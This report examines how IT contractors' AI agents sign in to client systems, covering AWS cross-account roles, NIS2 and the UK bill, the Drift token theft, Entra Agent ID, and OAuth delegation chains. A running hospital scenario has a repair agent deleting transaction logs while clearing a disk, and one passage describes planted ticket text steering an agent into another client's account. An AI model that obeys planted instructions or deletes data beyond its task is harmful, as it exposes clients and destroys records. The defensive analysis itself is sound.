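Amazon Web Services (AWS) has no single scheme like GDAP for resellers' technicians. Instead, it advises clients to create a role in their own accounts for the contractor to use. A trust policy names the contractor's AWS account as the one that may use the role, and a permission policy lists what the contractor may do. The permission policy might cover servers and databases but not user accounts, for example. When a ticket comes in, the contractor's software asks AWS for the role and gets temporary credentials. The security firm Praetorian points out that the contractor and the client therefore never have to share a secret key.

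AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains how a dishonest client could still trick the contractor into using the wrong role. Suppose another of the contractor's clients learns the name of the hospital's role, which is not a secret, and enters it on the contractor's website as its own. That client then asks for a report on its servers. The contractor's software requests the hospital's role, and AWS grants it because the request comes from the contractor's account. The contractor, now a confused deputy, gives the dishonest client a report on the hospital's servers.

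An external identifier prevents this. The contractor gives each client a different value, such as 12345 for the hospital and 67890 for the dishonest client. The hospital's trust policy accepts only requests that include 12345. The contractor's software always sends the value assigned to the client using it, so if the dishonest client enters the hospital's role, the software sends 67890 and AWS refuses the request. The value doesn't have to be secret, because the dishonest client can't change what the software sends. But the contractor must choose the values, because a client that could choose its own could choose 12345.

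FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* reports that Praetorian looked at 90 vendors and found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. Praetorian's study is several years old, and practice may have improved. AWS recommends that a contractor try each new role without the external ID and, if that works, refuse to store the role until the client has fixed its policy.

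If the hospital's server ran on AWS, the identifier would not have protected the transaction logs. The agent was working on the hospital's own ticket, so its request would have carried the right value. Nor would the identifier stop a thief who takes over the contractor's software, because that software adds the right value automatically. The identifier only keeps one client's requests out of another client's account, and an AI agent could weaken that protection. If the language model fills in the role and identifier itself, text planted in one client's ticket might cause it to use another client's role and identifier. Ordinary software should set both before the model receives the ticket.

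### Access for one job

The credentials that AWS issues for a role are temporary, but the role itself is still standing access.

In November 2025, AWS launched temporary delegation, which lets an outside firm request access for one job, such as "ad-hoc maintenance" (AWS, 2025). The firm lists the permissions it needs and for how long, up to 12 hours. Someone at the client approves or refuses, and any access granted ends automatically. According to AWS's *IAM temporary delegation*, the firm gets no permission that the approver lacks. However, only Amazon's own products and partners that have completed an onboarding process can make these requests, which may rule out many small contractors. A request can also include a new role that remains after the temporary access ends. AWS requires a limit on what that role can do, but a client that approves one gives the firm standing access again.

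Organizations can treat their own technicians similarly. With AWS's *Temporary elevated access management (TEAM)*, an open-source tool, a technician requests access to an account for a fixed time, an approver reviews the request, and the tool removes the access afterwards. AWS says the aim is to ensure that each use of such access has a business reason.

At the hospital, job-limited access would have stopped a thief from using the contractor's credentials on a night when no job was open. It would also have delayed the agent until someone there woke up and approved the request, which would have defeated the agent's purpose. The approver would probably have said yes, because deleting old files is a normal way to clear a disk. This kind of access suits planned work, such as monthly updates, much better than overnight emergencies.

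### The 2022 advisory

In May 2022, cybersecurity agencies from the UK, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US jointly published *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*. They advised contractors to require multi-factor authentication on accounts that reach clients' systems, keep clients' networks separate, and not reuse administrator credentials across clients. They also advised contractors to keep their most important logs for at least six months, because victims may take months to notice a break-in.

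The agencies also want clients to limit the contractor's accounts to the systems it manages and disable those accounts when they are not in use. The contract should state which side is responsible for each security task and require the contractor to report incidents and let the client see relevant logs.

The hospital's contractor would struggle to follow some of this advice. Its program uses one secret for 200 tenants, which is hard to reconcile with the advice on separate credentials. An agent that may have to clear a disk on any night also needs an account that works every night. But contractors have no legal duty to follow the advice unless a contract or regulation requires it.

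### Three sets of legal duties

The European Union adopted two laws in December 2022 that create legal duties. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, directly regulates managed service providers, the firms that install, run or maintain other organizations' systems on site or remotely, so it applies whether a technician or an AI agent does the work. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation for banks, insurers and other financial firms, affects most contractors through their contracts with those firms.

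The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring contractors under rules dating from 2018. Contractors have so far largely escaped government oversight, according to ITPro's *How the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill could impact MSPs*. Slaughter and May's *What will the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mean for your organisation* (2025) suggests that the extended rules would cover at least 900 of them.

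| | NIS2 | DORA | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors covered | Medium-sized and large ones, generally with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million | Technology suppliers to financial firms, with direct supervision only for those that EU authorities name as critical | Medium-sized and large ones, including firms based abroad, plus suppliers that regulators name as critical |
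| Security duties | Manage risks, including access control, backups and suppliers; senior managers must approve the measures | Accept contract terms on security, help with incidents and, for important services, inspections | Take appropriate measures to manage risks, with details to follow in later regulations |
| Reporting | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice | The financial firm reports, at the latest 24 hours after learning of a major incident; the contractor helps | First notice within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 hours, then notice to affected clients |
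| Largest penalties | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for large contractors, €7 million or 1.4% for medium-sized ones | For critical suppliers, up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious ordinary breaches, in the bill as introduced |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, through national laws due by October 2024, which many countries passed late | In force since January 2025 | Still before Parliament |

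Under NIS2, an event that damages data or makes it unavailable counts as an incident even without an attacker, but the contractor has to report it only if it is significant. One deleted archive at one hospital might not be significant, but the contractor would have a much harder time arguing that it had nothing to report if 60 copies of the agent deleted 60 archives on the same night.

DORA covers financial firms, so it would not help the hospital. A bank that used the same contractor for an important service would need a contract that let it inspect the contractor's work and set conditions on subcontracting. Those terms could let the bank find out which AI vendor the contractor used.

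The UK bill would give clients a right to be told about some incidents. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a contractor would have to identify the clients an incident had probably harmed, tell them after sending its full report to the Information Commissioner, and keep them informed. The contractor would also have to report some significant incidents that compromised a system's security without interrupting any service. That could matter for the hospital, where losing the archive interrupted nothing at first.

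The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the bill again on 7 December. Contractors will not have to comply with all of it at once, because the government will set the detailed duties on security and reporting through later regulations, after consulting the industry (Mayer Brown, 2025). ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects most of the practical effect around 2028.

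The government also proposed an amendment in October 2026 to help it find out how incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This amendment also depends on later regulations and consultation, so it does not yet specify what contractors should do differently with agents.

### Shared points of failure and the cost to small firms

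The government's main argument for regulating contractors, made in a House of Lords debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, is that their deep access to clients' systems attracts attackers. The market alone probably won't solve the problem. A hospital can compare contractors' prices but can't easily see how well each one protects its secrets, and has no say over its contractor's 199 other clients. If a break-in harms all 200, a liability cap may leave them with most of the loss. A regulator can demand better security on behalf of all the clients at once.

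Even with better security, many organizations still depend on the same firm. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records an amendment that would have addressed this by limiting how many customers a contractor could serve within a sector. A cap would limit the damage from a single break-in, but it might also force some hospitals to leave a good contractor for a worse one, and the right number is hard to determine.

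The usual objection to regulation is its cost to small firms. A contractor that must report incidents within 24 hours needs someone on duty at weekends who can recognise one, and that person costs about as much with 20 clients as with 200. Firms that work in several countries must also follow more than one set of rules. Flack (2026), in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*, describes security chiefs managing overlapping UK and EU regimes. If the cost leads small contractors to sell to larger ones, more clients will depend on fewer firms, which is the risk the rules are supposed to reduce.

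NIS2 and the UK bill do not cover most small contractors. This spares them much of the cost, but larger clients that are under the rules will still ask their suppliers for evidence of good security. It also leaves out contractors whose compromise could harm many businesses. REvil's attack through Kaseya hit about 25 businesses for each customer it attacked directly, and a contractor with fewer than 50 staff can look after that many.

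AI agents could widen that gap. If they let 15 technicians do the work of 60, a firm below the staff threshold could have standing access to hundreds of clients. The turnover test would catch some of these firms, and UK regulators could name others as critical suppliers, but only if they noticed them. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) lists that category among the bill's main extensions. The number of client systems a contractor can sign in to would be a better guide to the harm it could do than its headcount.

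## How a contractor's agent signs in to a client's systems

The way a contractor's agent signs in largely determines how many clients a thief can reach through that contractor. The agent can use a technician's account. It can use one application that the contractor has installed in every client's tenant, as the hospital's contractor does. The contractor can also use its own template to create an agent identity, which is a labelled account that belongs to one AI agent. Or the client can create the agent's account and keep control of it.

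| | Technician's account | One shared application | Contractor's template | Identity the client controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret | The contractor, often as a stored token | The contractor, with one secret for all clients | The contractor, with one secret for every agent made from the template | The client, though the contractor's software may need a copy |
| Who can revoke access | The contractor, by closing the account; the client, by ending the relationship | The client, for its own tenant; the contractor, for all of them | The client, for its own tenant; the contractor, for all of them | The client |
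| What the client sees | A technician at work | The contractor's program at work | An AI agent at work, but not the template's secrets | An AI agent at work, its secrets and any change to them |
| What one theft exposes | Every client the technician can reach | Every client that installed the application | Every agent made from the template, at every client | One client, unless the contractor keeps all its clients' secrets together |

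The choice of sign-in method matters when someone steals the credentials or the client wants to revoke the agent's access. It makes little difference when an agent deletes the wrong files while working on a genuine ticket.

### Borrowing a technician's account

Borrowing a technician's account is the quickest way to start, because the technician already has access and the client has nothing new to approve. The agent's software keeps a refresh token from the technician's sign-in, so the agent can keep working at night. The agent has only the technician's rights, which is a safeguard if those rights are narrow.

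If the contractor closes the technician's account to stop the agent, the technician is also locked out and may be the best person to repair the damage. A thief who copies the refresh token may get into the technician's email as well as the clients' systems. If the technician leaves the firm, the agent could stop working at every client on the same day.

An agent can also act for a technician under its own name. Microsoft's system for agent accounts, Entra Agent ID, supports this through its "on-behalf-of flow", but the technician is still the subject of the resulting token. An organization can write rules that restrict when agents can sign in, for example only from certain network addresses. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an online log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, these rules don't apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf. The organization has to write the rule for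 the user instead, and an administrator who didn't know that could think a rule was working when it wasn't.

### What thieves took from Salesloft Drift

With a separate application, the contractor can switch the agent off without locking anyone out. But the contractor then has standing access to every client's tenant. A theft in August 2025 gives some idea of the harm that can result when a company with such access sells an AI product.

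Drift is an AI sales chat agent owned by Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, a cloud service where they keep their customer records, and Drift held access tokens for those connections. Like the hospital's contractor, Salesloft was an outside firm with standing access to many organizations' data, though it didn't maintain their servers.

Thieves used Drift's tokens to copy records from Salesforce between 8 August and at least 18 August, according to an advisory from Google's security staff, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thieves then searched the records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. (A contractor's tickets could be just as useful to a thief, since people often paste passwords into them.) On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce,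 and the thefts stopped.

The number of victims is less certain than headlines suggested. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent*), while Salesforce said only that a "small number" of its customers were affected. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by September that the theft had affected them. These figures can all be right, because many victims would have had no reason to announce a theft. Several hundred victims seems a reasonable estimate, but Google's figure counts potential victims.

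Salesloft traced the cause to its account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. The intruders had used that account from March to June 2025, downloading code and adding a guest user. They then got into Drift's cloud environment on AWS and took the tokens. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* notes that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account or how they moved from there to AWS.

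Drift was valuable to the thieves because it stored customers' tokens. A second Google analyst told CyberScoop that with "a single token stolen from Salesloft" the thieves could access the tokens of any organization linked to Drift. Giving each customer a separate token offered little protection, because one intruder could collect them all. The thieves did not have to trick the chat agent, and the same theft could have happened to a product with no language model.

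Salesloft also misjudged how far the theft went, saying at first that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with keys that Salesloft could not revoke, so they had to cancel those keys themselves.

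At least one customer stopped the thieves without Salesloft's help. Okta, which sells sign-in software, had set its Salesforce tenant to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token from another address and failed. The hospital could ask its contractor for a similar list of addresses, although this wouldn't stop a thief who was already working from the contractor's own servers. These limits are also tedious to set up. CyberScoop explains that administrators usually do it by hand and need information from every vendor involved, so many companies don't bother.

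Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes a similar attack that began in late October 2025. Thieves stole tokens through Gainsight, another product that companies connect to Salesforce, and used them to get into an undisclosed number of Salesforce tenants.

### Template, tenant copy and agent identity

Microsoft built Entra Agent ID because it thought ordinary service principals suited programs that do the same thing every time, but not agents. It released a first preview in May 2025 and made the system generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). The system's three main parts are easiest to follow through an example in which the hospital's contractor moves its disk-clearing agent to Entra Agent ID.

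The contractor first creates a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, in its own tenant. The template describes the kind of agent and holds the secret or certificate that agents of that kind sign in with. When the hospital adds the template, Entra creates a copy, called a blueprint principal, in the hospital's tenant. The copy creates and removes agent identities, which are the accounts that the agents work under. The contractor might have one agent identity for the agent that sorts tickets and another for the one that repairs servers. Datadog Security Labs' study *Entra Agent ID* (2026) gives a limit of 250 agent identities per template in each tenant.

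The hospital's administrator has to consent twice, first to allow the template to be copied into the hospital's tenant, and then to grant the copy the permissions requested in the template. Each agent identity made from the copy inherits only the permissions that the contractor has marked as inheritable in the template and the hospital has approved for the copy.

The administrator could still lose track of what an agent can do. The security firm Compass Security tested the system in 2026 and found that an agent's own entry didn't list its inherited permissions. To find them, the administrator would have to check both the template's settings and the tenant copy.

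The agent identity has no secret of its own, so at 02:14 the contractor's software sends the template's secret to Entra and specifies which agent it is acting as. Entra returns an intermediate token that can only be exchanged for an access token in the agent's name. The software makes that exchange and uses the access token to reach the server.

A thief who copied the template's secret from the contractor could follow the same steps and get a token from Entra for any agent made from the template, in any tenant that had added the template. The hospital could not respond by changing a secret, because the only secret is in the contractor's tenant.

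The thief could also create new agents. Compass found that the tenant copy's token always included the right to do this, even when no administrator appeared to have approved it. Each new agent inherits the permissions that the hospital approved for the others. The thief must name a real user at the hospital as the agent's sponsor (the person responsible for it), but staff names are usually easy to find.

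If the hospital disables only the agent that misbehaved, whoever holds the template's secret can create another. To shut the contractor out, the hospital has to remove the tenant copy, which Microsoft describes as the way to remove a template from a tenant. In July 2026, Datadog Security Labs found that administrators could disable agents with a button in Entra's admin pages but could delete them only through a programming interface. Somebody at the hospital should probably practise the removal before it is urgent.

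The contractor can act faster and more widely by disabling the template in all tenants, which prevents every agent made from it from signing in. If 60 copies of the agent were deleting transaction logs, this would be much quicker than asking 60 administrators to disable their own copies. It would also stop the agents at the other 140 clients, which might have full disks that need clearing.

Microsoft acknowledges that a stolen template secret affects every agent under the template, and calls the number of templates "a security boundary decision". The contractor could create 200 templates, one per client, each with its own secret, so that one stolen secret would expose only one client. But if it kept all 200 secrets in one place, one breach could still expose every client, as with Drift's store of tokens.

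Datadog Security Labs argues that a stolen template can do more damage than a stolen ordinary application, because one template can cover many agents with different permissions. That is true if the contractor would otherwise have used a separate application for each job. If it would have put everything into one application, as the hospital's contractor did, a thief reaches the same 200 clients either way. Splitting the work among several agent identities still lets the client see which agent did what, so the new system does more to identify agents than to keep thieves out.

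### What Compass Security tested

The thief can use only the permissions that the client approved, and Microsoft limits what the client can approve. It bars agents from the Global Administrator role and from a list of high-risk permissions. Compass Security reported in June 2026 that it had tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 services, and that Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944.

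An agent needs permissions to do any work, and somebody still has to grant them, so the 944 shouldn't all be counted as security holes. Compass classed six of the 944 as dangerous because they could help an attacker take over the tenant. Five of the six concern who holds administrator roles or belongs to privileged groups. Compass used one of these five to make an ordinary account a Global Administrator. An agent can't be given that role itself, but with the right permission it could give the role to somebody else.

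The sixth permission lets an agent change the tenant's applications, including by adding secrets to them. Microsoft blocks a broader permission that allows the same thing. The SolarWinds intruders added secrets to their victims' applications in 2020, and another intruder could do the same through an agent with this permission. In July 2026, Datadog Security Labs found a similar gap in permissions that let an agent change how any user in the tenant signs in. Microsoft seems to block permissions by name, so a narrower permission with much the same effect can get past the block.

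An agent that clears disks needs none of these permissions. A careful administrator would refuse them, but one used to approving whatever the contractor asks for might not. Compass also showed that an attacker could create its own template and send an administrator a link to approve it, without involving a contractor. Limiting who may approve new programs would help.

For the hospital's database server, Azure roles matter more than any of the six. Compass found no restriction on which Azure roles an agent identity could hold, and an agent could even be an owner. A template can't hold Azure roles, so a new agent created by a thief would not inherit any. The thief would instead sign in as the existing repair agent, which already has an Azure role.

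Compass also ran about 460 tests of who could alter templates, tenant copies and agent identities, and 60 attempts succeeded. Some people are supposed to be able to make these changes. For example, a template's owner has to be able to replace an old secret. The 13% of attempts that succeeded should therefore not all be counted as failures.

A template's owners, and staff with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role, could make every change to the template that Compass tried, including adding a new secret. So a thief may not need the contractor's existing secret. They could instead take over the account of the technician who set up the template, then add another secret and leave the old one working.

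This also limits what the contractor gains by getting rid of secrets. Microsoft recommends secrets and certificates only for development and testing. It prefers managed identities, with which Azure itself confirms the identity of the server running the software, so there is no secret for a thief to copy. But an owner can still add one. According to Datadog Security Labs, a client that uses an outside template can't see the template's secrets, and the client's sign-in log shows a secret only after somebody has used it. The client would therefore not see a secret that an intruder had added for later until it was used.

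Reassuringly, Compass found that two older administrator roles, which control ordinary applications, gave no control over agents, and that sponsors could do nothing technical except add more sponsors. The research took about two weeks and did not cover the rules that restrict sign-ins. In a well-run tenant, those rules might have stopped some of the attacks.

### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft had already fixed one serious flaw before Compass published. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how staff with the Agent ID Administrator role could take over service principals unrelated to agents. The security company Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April, according to The Hacker News (2026).

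It is less clear whether Microsoft has since blocked the six permissions. None of them was on its list of blocked permissions in May 2026. The log of documentation changes listed no wider block by early November, but it may not cover the page with that list. A client would be wise to assume that agents can still receive the six permissions, and to check.

The same log records other changes since the tests. Organizations can now give agents custom roles, which makes an agent's access more flexible but harder to judge from the role's name. Sponsors can now disable an agent but can't re-enable it. A policy in preview warns owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. This could catch agents that a client forgot when it changed contractors, but not active agents with too much access.

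Some of the protection also costs extra. To write sign-in rules for agents, an organization needs Microsoft 365 E7, or Microsoft's Agent 365 licence together with one of its other plans. A hospital might have one of these options, but a dental practice with six computers probably wouldn't.

### An identity that the client controls

Datadog Security Labs suggests that before a client adds an outside template, it should ask whether it can create its own version in its own tenant. The hospital would then hold the secret and could set an alarm for any new secret. It could also shut out the contractor's agent without asking the contractor, and a theft from another client's tenant would not affect it.

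The contractor's software still has to prove to the hospital's tenant that it is the right agent. The hospital could give the contractor a copy of the secret, which is simple but recreates the problem of one firm holding 200 secrets. It could instead trust the platform where the agent runs to confirm the agent's identity, which is called federation. Microsoft supports this for agents built on outside platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock. Federation leaves no secret to copy, but an intruder who takes over the contractor's account on that platform may still be able to sign in. A third option is to run the agent on the hospital's own Azure server with a managed identity, so that the contractor never holds the means of signing in and only sends the agent its work. An intruder at the contractor could also send the agent work, but could do damage only through the agent.

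Contractors have good reasons to dislike letting each client control the agent's identity. The contractor would have to deal with 200 identities that 200 administrators had set up slightly differently, instead of maintaining one template. An expired certificate at one client could stop the agent from clearing a disk there. Many small clients hired a contractor because they had nobody to manage their systems, so they would ask the contractor to manage the agent's identity too, and the contractor's staff would then control it. Even at the hospital, the broad roles that contractors often hold under GDAP might let them change the identity. This arrangement makes most sense for clients with their own security staff.

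### Six clients or 200

Whichever party holds the secret, the contractor can reduce what a thief finds by opening each client's systems only while there is a job to do. Suppose each of its 200 clients has three jobs a day, and each job gets a token that lasts 15 minutes. (The tokens in Compass's examples lasted about 10 or 20 minutes, so this is realistic.) The average number of clients open at any moment is:

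200 clients × 3 jobs × 15 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day = 6.25

A thief who copied every live token at a random moment would get into about six clients' systems and have, on average, seven or eight minutes left in each. With a standing credential that all clients share, the thief would get into 200 clients' systems and could stay until somebody noticed.

Jobs often aren't spread evenly over the day, so the number open at once can be higher than the average. If a faulty update fills disks at 60 clients on the same night, at least 60 jobs may be open at once. On the evening of a monthly update, jobs could be open at nearly all clients.

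It also assumes that the thief copies the tokens once and leaves. The contractor starts 25 jobs an hour, so a thief who stayed for an hour and copied each new token could reach about 31 clients. If each client's jobs came eight hours apart, a thief who stayed for eight hours would get a token for all 200. Fifteen minutes at each client is little time to copy data by hand, but the Drift thieves had written a program to do it, and a program can copy a lot in that time. Short-lived tokens protect well against a single leak, such as a log file containing tokens that someone posts by mistake, but much less well against an intruder who stays for weeks.

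A more serious limit is that the figure of six holds only if the thief can't get new tokens. In the usual template set-up, the contractor's software keeps the template's secret and uses it to request a token whenever it needs one. A thief who takes over that software gets the secret as well as the tokens, and can reach 200 clients instead of six.

The contractor has to keep the secret away from the agent to benefit from short-lived tokens. A small issuing service, with no language model in it, could hold the secret and issue a token only when a ticket is open, valid only for that ticket's client. The agent would receive only the token. If a planted instruction misled the agent, or a thief took over the machine it ran on, the harm would mostly be limited to the clients whose tickets were open at the time.

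An intruder who controls the issuing service can create a token for any client at any hour, with or without a ticket. Short token lifetimes then give little protection, because the intruder can replace each token as it expires. The SolarWinds intruders had similar power once they had copied a victim's signing key. The contractor can make such a takeover harder by letting very few people change the service and keeping it on a separate machine, and the client can look for tokens that match no ticket. Neither can do much about flaws in the issuer above them both, which is Microsoft. *One Token to rule them all*, by a security researcher, describes a past flaw in how Microsoft's systems issued and checked certain tokens. A token from one tenant could have opened almost any other, and no setting in a client's tenant would have prevented it.

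## Passing authority from person to agent to sub-agent

An agent identity shows the hospital which agent signed in to its server, but not where that agent's authority came from. On the night of the full disk, that authority passed from a technician to a sorting agent and then to a repair agent. Before trusting the repair agent, the hospital would want to know that the chain began with someone entitled to start it and that neither agent gained extra rights along the way.

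The usual starting point is OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693), a standard that Jones and colleagues published in 2020. A program gives an authorization server one token and receives another suited to the next step.

### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose for now that the hospital and the contractor share one authorization server. The technician is asleep, but the contractor's software can use a stored refresh token to get an access token in the technician's name.

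The sorting agent sends the server a request containing two tokens. The subject token identifies the party the agent will act for, here the technician. The actor token identifies the party that will act, here the sorting agent. The request can also specify the scope the agent needs and the service where it will use the new token.

The server checks both tokens. The technician's token may have a "may_act" field, which names a party allowed to act for the technician, and the server can use it to reject requests from anyone else. If the request passes, the server issues a new token that keeps the technician as its subject and names the sorting agent as the current actor in its "act" field.

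The sorting agent hands this token to the repair agent, which makes an exchange of its own. The token it has just received becomes the subject token, and its own token is the actor token. After these two hand-overs, a shortened version of the result looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "technician@contractor.example",
  "aud": "https://database.hospital.example",
  "scope": "files.read files.delete",
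  "exp": 1796092140,
  "act": {
    "sub": "repair-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "sorting-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the previous one. The "aud" field gives the service that should accept the token. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 02:29.

If the sorting agent had left out the actor token, the new token would have named only the technician, which is impersonation. Even when a request includes both tokens, the authorization server's operator decides whether the new token names both parties.

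The operator also decides whether a program must prove its identity before it exchanges a token. Jones and colleagues point out that without this proof, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that each party may pass on no more authority than it holds. Let P(n) be the set of actions that the token permits after hand-over n, and let exp(n) be its expiry time. The technician's original token is number 0. For every later token, the rule requires:

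P(n) ⊆ P(n−1) and exp(n) ≤ exp(n−1)

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", so the two sets can be equal. If the rule holds at every hand-over, the last token can't permit anything the first didn't or outlast it. For example, the technician's token might allow reading files, deleting files and restarting the database until 03:10. The sorting agent's token might allow only reading and deleting files, until 02:40, and the repair agent's might allow the same two actions until 02:29.

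Token exchange lets an authorization server follow this rule but doesn't require it to. Jones and colleagues suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, and leave the details to each operator. An exchange creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. In one of the standard's examples, the new token expires 3,550 seconds, or nearly an hour, after the old one. Revoking the old token doesn't cancel the new one unless the operator has built that in.

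The hospital's database server can't make up for lax checks by the authorization server. It receives the final scope and the names of the earlier actors, but not what each of them was allowed to do. The standard also excludes those names from access decisions, treating earlier actors as "informational only". If the contractor discovered at 02:12 that someone had taken over the sorting agent, a database server that followed the standard could not refuse the repair agent's token just because the sorting agent was named in it.

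### When the hospital runs its own authorization server

A hospital and its contractor may well have separate authorization servers. In that case, the hospital's database server accepts only tokens from the hospital's authorization server, which has no record of the contractor's technician or agents.

Identity chaining is a way to carry the request across. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the OAuth standards, is still drafting it. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how it would work between agents. In the hospital's case, the sorting agent asks the contractor's authorization server for a token exchange and names the hospital's authorization server as the destination. It receives a signed authorization grant, which the database server would not accept, and passes it to the repair agent. The repair agent presents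 the grant to the hospital's authorization server, which checks the contractor's signature and issues its own token for the database server.

The hospital's authorization server can issue a narrower token than the contractor asked for, or refuse all the contractor's grants at once. But a valid signature proves only that the contractor's server made the statement. The hospital still has to trust the contractor's claim that the technician exists and gave the instruction.

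Either server may also rename, add or remove details as information passes between them, and the identity chaining draft does not specify how the changed details should look. The contractor may have good reason to remove some, since a full chain reveals how it has organized its agents and perhaps the names of its staff.

The contractor's signing key would also be as tempting to a thief as the one the SolarWinds intruders copied, because it could sign grants addressed to all 200 clients. Each client can limit its loss by capping the access that any grant from the contractor can give.

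### Two drafts that carry the limits along

Two proposals from 2026 would let the hospital's server check that authority shrank at each hand-over. Both are individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and neither is a standard. The June draft, by Liu and colleagues, expires on 8 December 2026 unless renewed. The August draft, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), runs until 28 February 2027. Both were first versions, so anyone planning to build on them should look for newer ones.

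Liu and colleagues keep the "act" field and add a list called "delegation_chain", with one record for each time an agent passes authority to another. Each record includes the identities of both agents, the time, and the authorization server's signature. It can also include the limits that applied at that step and a signature from the agent that passed on the authority.

The proposal is weaker because its limits are optional. In its simplest form, a record has no scope of its own and the token shows only the final scope, so the database server must again trust that the authorization server narrowed the scope at each step. The extra signature is meant to stop a dishonest or compromised authorization server from inventing a hand-over, but it protects the hospital less here because the contractor would hold both the server's key and the agents' keys.

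The draft also allows the server to pause a hand-over until a person approves it. It recommends this for high-risk work, such as deleting data, even if the person has authorized the agent before. Elsewhere, it lets the server skip this approval when a standing authorization covers the job. A contractor that followed the recommendation would have to wake the technician to approve deletions every time a disk filled up, so most would probably rely on standing authorizations.

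Asor instead has the agent present the whole series of tokens, from the first to its own, each stating its permissions in full. Each later token contains a hash of the one before it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the earlier token. An agent therefore can't replace an earlier token with a broader one to make its own look narrower. The database server compares each token with its predecessor and refuses the request if the later token has broader permissions or a later expiry time.

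The limits can be more specific than "delete files". A token might allow deletion only in folders whose path begins with "/db/tmp/", and only up to a maximum number of files. If one token has a limit that the next lacks, the server treats the next token as wider and refuses it. It also refuses any kind of limit it doesn't recognise.

In this first version, the first token must be signed with a key that the server trusts, but the checking steps don't specify whose key must sign the later ones. If any key would do, a thief who copied the repair agent's tokens could add another one issued to themselves. Requiring each later token to be signed with the previous holder's key would fix this, and may be what Asor intends.

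| | Token exchange (RFC 8693) | June draft | August draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the token shows about earlier steps | Names of earlier actors | Names, times and signatures, with limits optional | Every earlier token, with its permissions and expiry |
| Who checks that authority shrank | The authorization server, if its operator chooses | The authorization server, and the receiving service where the records include limits | The receiving service, each time |
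| Suggested maximum number of hand-overs | None | 5 | A low number, such as 5 |
| Suggested token lifetime | Short, with no figure | 5 to 15 minutes | Seconds to minutes for the agent doing the work |
| Effect of revoking one hand-over | Up to the operator | Everything after it becomes invalid | Everything after it can become invalid, if local policy says so |

Longer chains also make tokens larger. Liu and colleagues estimate 500 to 1,000 bytes for each record, so five hand-overs would add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes. Many web servers accept only about 8 kilobytes of header data per request. The hospital's two hand-overs would fit easily.

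Other proposals address many of the same problems. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, tries to make the "act" field consistent across different kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six versions of a chain, which differ partly in how much of it they disclose. Asor cites two more proposals and hopes to merge with them. At least six drafts are in circulation, so a contractor that builds for one now may find that its clients' software requires another.

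### Offline checks and quick revocation

Under Asor's proposal, the database server can check a chain without contacting an authorization server. Maintenance can therefore continue when the authorization server is down or unreachable, which may be when a client most needs a repair.

The drawback is that the database server may not have a record of a recent revocation. Asor addresses this with a list of revoked tokens that the server downloads from time to time. Suppose the server downloads the list at 02:10 and again at 02:40, and the contractor revokes the repair agent's token at 02:20. The server will keep accepting the token until it expires at 02:29, which gives the agent nine more minutes, long enough to delete an archive.

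Liu and colleagues describe the alternative, in which the database server checks with the authorization server that a token is still valid. Checking every time catches a revocation immediately, but nothing works when the authorization server is unreachable. They accept short token lifetimes as a substitute where constant checking is impractical.

For the hospital, a mixture seems best. Its server could check offline before letting an agent read a log, and online before letting it delete anything. If the server can't get an answer, a deletion can usually wait for a technician. Even instant revocation helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and the repair agent needed only a moment to delete the archive.

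### Asking a live service before each action

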